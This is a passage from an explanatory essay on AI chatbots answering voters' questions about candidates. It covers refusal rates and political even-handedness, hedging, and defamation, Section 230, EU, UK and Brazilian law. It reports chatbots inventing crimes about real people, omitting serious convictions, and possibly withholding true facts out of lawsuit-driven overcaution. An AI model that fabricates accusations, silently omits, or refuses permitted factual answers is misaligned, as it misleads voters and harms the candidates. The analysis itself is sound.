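A plain count of refusals doesn't show whether a model treats both sides equally. A model that refuses 10% of requests from each side is less biased than one that refuses 6% from one side and none from the other, yet it gets the worse score. A low refusal rate doesn't guarantee fairness either. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro refused less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro (7% against 8%) but scored lower on even-handedness (82% against 91%).

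Companies also present fewer refusals as an improvement in itself. Meta announced that Llama 4 refused under 2% of prompts on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. In Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025), Jesse Dodge of the Allen Institute for AI objected that refusals are "an important part of building a model". Dodge has a point on factual questions. Most standard tests of models already give no credit for "I don't know", and if bias tests penalise it as well, companies have two reasons to train their models to guess.

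The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because bias tests mostly consist of requests for arguments and essays. A model can write a persuasive case for either party's health policy and still decline to guess at a candidate's criminal record. OpenAI also counts only refusals "without a valid justification", and a lack of reliable sources ought to be a valid one. To find out whether refusals are unfair to some candidates, testers would need to ask the same factual questions about opponents with similar amounts of coverage, compare the refusal rates, and check how many of the refused questions the model could have answered correctly.

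### Between answering and declining

When a chatbot can't fully answer a question about a candidate, it can usually give the facts that pass the threshold and say what it has left out. If it knows that Ruiz is the treasurer but has only weak evidence of how she voted in 2023, it can state her office and direct the voter to the legislature's records for the vote.

A partial answer is misleading if the chatbot doesn't say that it left something out. Noels and colleagues looked for descriptions that omitted a serious crime, such as a war crime, that at least 80% of the models attributed to the same person. GPT-4o did this for 9% of the 310 figures from a group of developed countries whom the models had linked to such crimes. Some omissions may simply reflect shorter answers, and agreement between models doesn't prove an accusation. But voters can miss an omission more easily than a refusal,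 because a biography that leaves out a conviction gives them no reason to look elsewhere.

Stating uncertainty helps only if the warnings appear on the answers most likely to be wrong. If a chatbot hedges as often as the models in *Wrong with Confidence* did and is wrong 10% of the time, about 20% of its hedged answers are wrong, compared with 9% of the rest. Most hedged answers are therefore still correct. A standard disclaimer on every answer is even less useful to voters because it doesn't distinguish riskier answers from safer ones. Giving the specific reason for doubt is more useful, for example, "The only source I found for this is Pike's campaign website."

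Sometimes the chatbot can remove the doubt by asking a question. If a voter asks who is running for county commission without naming the county, p is close to zero, and asking which county can raise it a great deal. Kalai and colleagues note that their simple scoring rule doesn't cover some ways of signaling uncertainty, including asking questions, hedging and omitting details.

A link beside the answer reduces the harm from errors if voters use it to check. With k = 9, if a third of the people who receive a wrong answer discover the mistake through the link, the effective value of k falls to 6 and the threshold falls from 0.92 to about 0.89. If only a tenth do, the threshold falls to about 0.91. Since few people click on sources, a link justifies relaxing the standard slightly, but an answer that would clearly fail without the link should still be withheld.

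Quoting official records is probably the best way to answer questions about a politician's votes or criminal cases. The chatbot would give the bill's number, the date and the recorded vote, or the charge, the court and the outcome, with as little rewording as possible. Peters and colleagues found that models very reliably report a party's position from a clear passage about it, and BallotBot's results show that people can learn more from such a chatbot than from the document itself.

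Records can still mislead. A legislator may vote against a school funding bill because it provides too little money, or vote for it at one stage and against it at another. A court record may concern a different Ana Ruiz, so the chatbot should match more than the name before it reports a charge. Records also favour candidates who have served in a legislature, since others have no votes to quote. For Pike, the chatbot could quote her campaign page and label it as her own account. The voter would learn what she promises, but this wouldn't help them judge whether to believe her.

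## Legal responsibility for a false answer

If a chatbot falsely tells voters that Ana Ruiz took a bribe, she may want a court to hold someone responsible. But much of the law on election falsehoods depends on what a speaker knew or intended, as does American defamation law for public figures. When nobody prompted the chatbot to make the error, the voter wanted the truth, nobody at the company had read the answer, and the model has no intentions that a court could examine.

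Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* suggests courts may instead ask whether the company was reckless in designing, training or releasing a model likely to make false statements, or whether it failed to correct them after a complaint.

### Actual malice

In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice". Under the Supreme Court's 1964 decision in *New York Times v. Sullivan*, this means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and it has little to do with spite. The plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil claims require. If the defendant is a company, the plaintiff must show that the people responsible for the publication had this state of mind.

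The Supreme Court applied the standard to candidates in 1971, so even a first-time school board candidate will probably have to meet it. A private person usually needs to prove only negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care.

The standard suits newspapers, where an editor reads a story before it appears and can later testify about it. No one at OpenAI reads ChatGPT's answer before the user does. This difference mattered in *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in May 2025. A journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation, and it falsely answered that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl worked out within 90 minutes that ChatGPT had made this up.

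The court ruled for OpenAI on three separate grounds, which Eric Goldman's blog, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), sets out:

- *Meaning*: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. He had seen OpenAI's warnings, he knew that ChatGPT made things up, and the lawsuit was newer than the model's knowledge cutoff.
- *Fault*: Walters proved neither negligence nor actual malice.
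- *Damages*: Walters admitted that he had lost nothing.

A candidate could probably overcome the first and third grounds, because many voters have no particular reason to doubt an answer about a governor's race, and some candidates will have evidence of harm. The second is harder to overcome. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) reports that the court held that actual malice includes being aware that one is likely to be circulating false information. But the court wanted evidence that someone at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer was probably false. Knowing that its models hallucinate, as every AI company does, was not enough. The court also rejected the argument that releasing a model known to make mistakes is negligent in itself, since a developer would then be liable "no matter the care it took to reduce the risk of errors".

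OpenAI also won partly because Walters did not challenge the company's expert, who called its efforts to reduce hallucinations industry-leading. A better-prepared plaintiff might have more success. Goldman's blog points out that if warnings like OpenAI's are enough to defeat a claim, lawsuits of this kind have no future.

### What notice changes

Walters had no evidence that OpenAI knew about the false story in advance. A plaintiff who has already complained to the company has a stronger case, and later lawsuits rely on such complaints.

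Robby Starbuck, the activist named in one of Gemma's false stories, sued Meta in April 2025 because Meta AI had falsely linked him to the US Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. They settled that August, so no court decided whether Meta was liable. Starbuck went on to advise Meta on AI bias.

Starbuck sued Google in October 2025 over 22 statements, including that he had been accused of raping a minor, that he had shot a man in the leg and that he had taken part in the Capitol riot. The statements date from 14 August to 17 October, after his lawyers had written to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August. The Delaware judge in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams (2026), refused to dismiss the case on 24 July 2026. It has moved on to discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence.

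The ruling is a limited victory for Starbuck, because under Delaware's standard a plaintiff only has to show that he could possibly win on the facts alleged. Adams had not seen the two letters. She reasoned that they might have identified the same 22 falsehoods and reached the staff responsible for Google's AI, who might then have done nothing. If so, Starbuck would have evidence of actual malice. She also let him rely on statements by Google's AI that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and was deliberately biased against him. Both statements may prove to be much weaker evidence after discovery, since chatbots are unreliable sources about themselves.

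Google argued that its warnings ruled out actual malice, as OpenAI's warnings had in Georgia. Adams declined to decide that question without knowing what the warnings contained and who saw them. The Georgia court had ruled after discovery, so the two decisions do not conflict.

A federal court in Illinois has allowed part of a similar case to proceed. James Keene, a former FBI operative, got a suspected serial killer to confide in him in prison, a story later told in the television series *Black Bird*. In May 2025, Google's AI Overviews stated that Keene himself was serving a life sentence for murdering three women, apparently a mix-up of the two men. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Keene must prove actual malice because the court treats him as a limited public figure. His amended complaint, filed on 14 October 2026, alleges that he complained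 repeatedly from May 2025, that Google apologised privately, and that false statements were still appearing in late September 2026.

It is unclear how specific a complaint has to be. Suppose Ruiz tells a company on 1 October that its chatbot has invented a bribery charge. If the chatbot repeats the charge on 10 October, she can argue that the company knew it was false. If it invents a drink-driving conviction instead, the company can reply that nobody had told it about that claim. Starbuck's list raises the same problem because the falsehoods vary so much. A court could find a company reckless if it knows its model keeps inventing crimes about one person and does nothing. That would go further than *Walters*, where the company knew only that its model sometimes made mistakes about people in general.

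### A plaintiff who is not a public figure

Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, has a stronger claim than any of these men. It alleges that AI Overviews falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing it, and cited pages that mentioned no such lawsuit. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract after reading about the supposed lawsuit. The company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million.

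Wolf River appears not to be a public figure and can point to lost sales, which makes its case considerably stronger, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to a Minnesota state court because Google had missed the 30-day deadline for moving it to federal court. The case appears to be still undecided.

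### Section 230

A company might avoid all these questions if Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protected it. This 1996 law prevents anyone from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It does not protect a service that helped create the information, which many courts determine by asking whether the service "materially contributed" to what made the content unlawful.

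The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes arguments for and against immunity. A chatbot writes new sentences and sometimes makes claims that appear in none of its sources, so its maker looks like a creator of the content. But it also responds to a user's prompt and draws on text that other people wrote, and courts have protected search engines that shorten and rearrange such text. Immunity may therefore depend on the product and the statement. If a chatbot quotes a false accusation word for word from a website, its maker has a fairly good argument for immunity. If it invents a state trooper, as Gemma did in the Blackburn case, its maker can't attribute the claim to another author.

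The closest ruling so far came in an advertising case, *Bouck v. Meta*, in which investors alleged that Meta's AI tools had written parts of fraudulent Facebook advertisements. A federal judge in California decided in March 2026 that Section 230 did not protect Meta at that stage, because the added wording was Meta's own creation. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, describes the ruling as a sign that the law may give little protection to new text from AI. But the judge dismissed the case in June under federal securities law, so no higher court will rule on the Section 230 question in this case.

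Ron Wyden, the senator who co-wrote Section 230, said in February 2026 that it should not protect AI companies from claims about content they generate. SiliconANGLE (2026) also quotes a critic, Miers, who objected that AI systems also rank, sort and edit other people's material. Miers argued that a blanket exclusion would endanger activities the law has long protected.

Companies have relied on Section 230 less than one might expect. Google did not raise it in its motion to dismiss Starbuck's suit, and accepted for the purposes of that motion that an AI's output can be defamatory. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) finds that many early cases about conversational AI don't depend on Section 230. A company may prefer to argue that the plaintiff can't show actual malice rather than risk a ruling that Section 230 never covers chatbots.

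### What this means for candidates

None of these American plaintiffs was running for office. The closest case to a candidate's is that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. *Libel by Chatbot?* (Browning, 2026) begins its survey of chatbot libel with his dispute with OpenAI, which never came to trial.

An American candidate would face the same standard as Starbuck and Keene but have much less time. Starbuck waited nine months for a ruling that only let his case continue. A candidate who discovers a false story in September needs it gone by November, and a payment two years later won't bring back lost votes. The candidate would also struggle to value those votes in money, and to prove who saw the story, since most chatbot conversations are private. Writing to the company immediately takes little effort and may get the answer fixed. It also creates evidence that the company knew about the error,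 which Walters lacked.

Defamation law also covers only some kinds of error. It can cover a false claim that a candidate committed a crime, because that damages the candidate's reputation. A false claim that Ruiz voted against a school funding bill might lose her more votes, but a court could well find nothing disgraceful in voting against a bill. Joan Pike has no claim if a chatbot leaves her out, and no candidate will sue over a flattering mistake. A voter who misses a deadline because of a wrong answer has not been defamed either.

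### Risk assessments in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks their services pose, including risks to elections. This duty applies regardless of anyone's intentions.

The European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI must assess and mitigate risks, undergo independent audits, give researchers access to data and publish reports. It has four months to comply, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026), and Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* gives the deadline as January 2027. Google Search and Microsoft's Bing have had the same status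 since 2023, so the AI answers inside them should fall under the same duties.

The Act therefore covers some chatbots, but perhaps not all of their answers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. If ChatGPT answers a question about a candidate from its training alone, it isn't clear that the answer counts as search, even though such answers are more likely to be out of date. The duties don't apply to chatbots with too few users, however inaccurate their answers are.

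A risk assessment also concerns patterns of error. It might reveal that a chatbot regularly names defeated candidates, but it would not necessarily help a candidate who is the subject of a single false story.

### Injunctions and data protection

A Munich court ruling shows how European law can help in a single case. The court issued an injunction against Google after its AI Overviews linked two publishing companies to scams on the basis of a warning notice about a different company. According to the Australian university UTS (2026), Google had relied on rules in the Digital Services Act that protect search engines when they merely pass on other people's content, unless someone has notified them of an obvious violation. Google disputes the decision (So, 2026).

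German law does not require proof of fault for an injunction like this, so a German candidate would not have to show that anyone at Google knew the statement was false. German courts can also issue interim injunctions within weeks, which is fast enough to matter in a campaign. An injunction stops the falsehood but does not compensate for harm already done.

Politicians can also use data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. People, including politicians, can also demand correction of false data about themselves without proving malice or a damaged reputation. Ruiz could use this right against a wrong birthplace as well as an invented bribe.

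False answers about a politician are technically hard to correct because a language model, unlike a database, has no single entry for the person that a company can edit. In 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to the country's data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could block it only by blocking everything else about the person.

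### Britain's offence and Brazil's ban

In British election law, the offence in section 106 of the Representation of the People Act 1983 seems well suited to invented scandals. It is illegal to make or publish a false statement of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct to affect the election result. People who reasonably believed the statement have a defence. In 2010 an election court removed Phil Woolas, a member of Parliament, from his seat because his campaign leaflets contained false claims about an opponent.

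A chatbot could invent the same claims without anyone committing the offence, because neither the company nor the voter would be trying to affect the result. The offence also does not cover false statements about a candidate's political positions. Libel law is more useful to a British candidate than to an American one. In England and Wales, claimants must show serious harm to their reputation but need not prove actual malice, and a publisher who defends a statement as true must prove that it is.

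In May 2026 the Electoral Commission, which oversees British elections, called for new controls, and Demos urged the government to close a gap in the regulation of unreliable AI services. A new offence modelled on section 106 would not close it, because prosecutors would still have to prove a purpose. A duty on companies to test their chatbots before elections, or to correct errors that candidates report, would not require that proof.

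Under the Brazilian electoral court's rules for 2026, chatbots may not recommend candidates, even if a user asks. Officials can check compliance by asking a chatbot whom to vote for, without needing to know why it answered as it did. Ekō got recommendations from Grok months after the rules took effect, although The Brazilian Report later found that chatbots declined to choose.

The ban does little to prevent errors. It removes the false reasons a chatbot might give for a recommendation, but a chatbot can obey it and still deny that a politician was convicted. The court's 2024 rules come closer to a duty to correct. They make online services jointly liable if they fail to immediately remove certain content during a campaign, including serious falsehoods about the voting process. It is uncertain how this applies to private answers, since a chatbot may generate the same falsehood for the next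 voter after the company has dealt with the first answer.

### Paying, testing and correcting

These laws rely on three main remedies, and each suits different errors.

| | Liability after harm | Duty to test and report | Duty to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | American defamation law | Digital Services Act | EU data protection law |
| Who has to act first | The politician | The company | Usually the politician |
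| Proof of knowledge or intent | Needed in candidates' cases | Not needed | Not needed |
| Errors it suits | Invented misconduct | Repeated errors, including omissions and wrong voting rules | False facts about a named person |
| Main weakness | Too slow for an election | May miss an error about one candidate | Someone has to find the error |

A duty to test is the most promising option for low-profile candidates, because they are unlikely to discover what chatbots tell voters about them and few can afford a lawsuit. But the company would have to include such candidates in its tests, since a report on famous politicians alone could satisfy a regulator and still miss most of the problem.

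A duty to correct works best for errors that a chatbot repeats, such as Grok's false claim about ballot deadlines in 2024. xAI corrected that claim without a legal duty to do so, but only after Grok had repeated it for about ten days. A legal deadline of a day or two might have shortened that period considerably. Liability is a useful backstop for companies that ignore complaints, but it is much less useful as the main safeguard because so few errors about politicians would lead to a successful claim.

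### Would liability lead to refusals?

Companies might respond to the risk of lawsuits by having their chatbots say less about politicians, since people can sue over a false accusation but not over a true fact that a chatbot withheld. Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, expects the Munich ruling to make AI search products stop naming businesses they can't clearly identify. Chatbots could also stop naming obscure candidates with common names.

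Under the break-even formula for answering, a chatbot needed to be 98% sure before it reported a criminal charge against Ruiz, because the penalty for a false answer was 39 times the value of a correct one. If the risk of a lawsuit raised that penalty to 99, the threshold would rise to 99.2%. A chatbot that was 98.5% sure of a real charge would then withhold it from voters.

Starbuck's suit against Meta alleged that the company eventually removed his name from its chatbot's written responses while the false claims remained in its data, according to The Daily Signal. OpenAI appears to have blocked Hood's name for similar reasons. Blocking a name is tolerable for someone who wants privacy, but a candidate needs voters to be able to learn about them.

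The objection is strongest against a rule that makes companies pay for every false answer. It is weaker against liability that begins only after a complaint, because the company has little to fear from a first honest mistake and no reason to stop its chatbot from discussing politicians in general. But a politician could report a true answer about a criminal conviction as false, and a cautious company might remove it without checking.

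Lawmakers could reduce both risks by requiring evidence with each complaint and by refusing to count the removal of a candidate's name as a correction. They could also protect chatbots that accurately quote official records, much as most American states already protect newspapers that fairly report court proceedings. If the newspaper protection covered chatbots, a company could report a conviction from the court record without much fear of a lawsuit.
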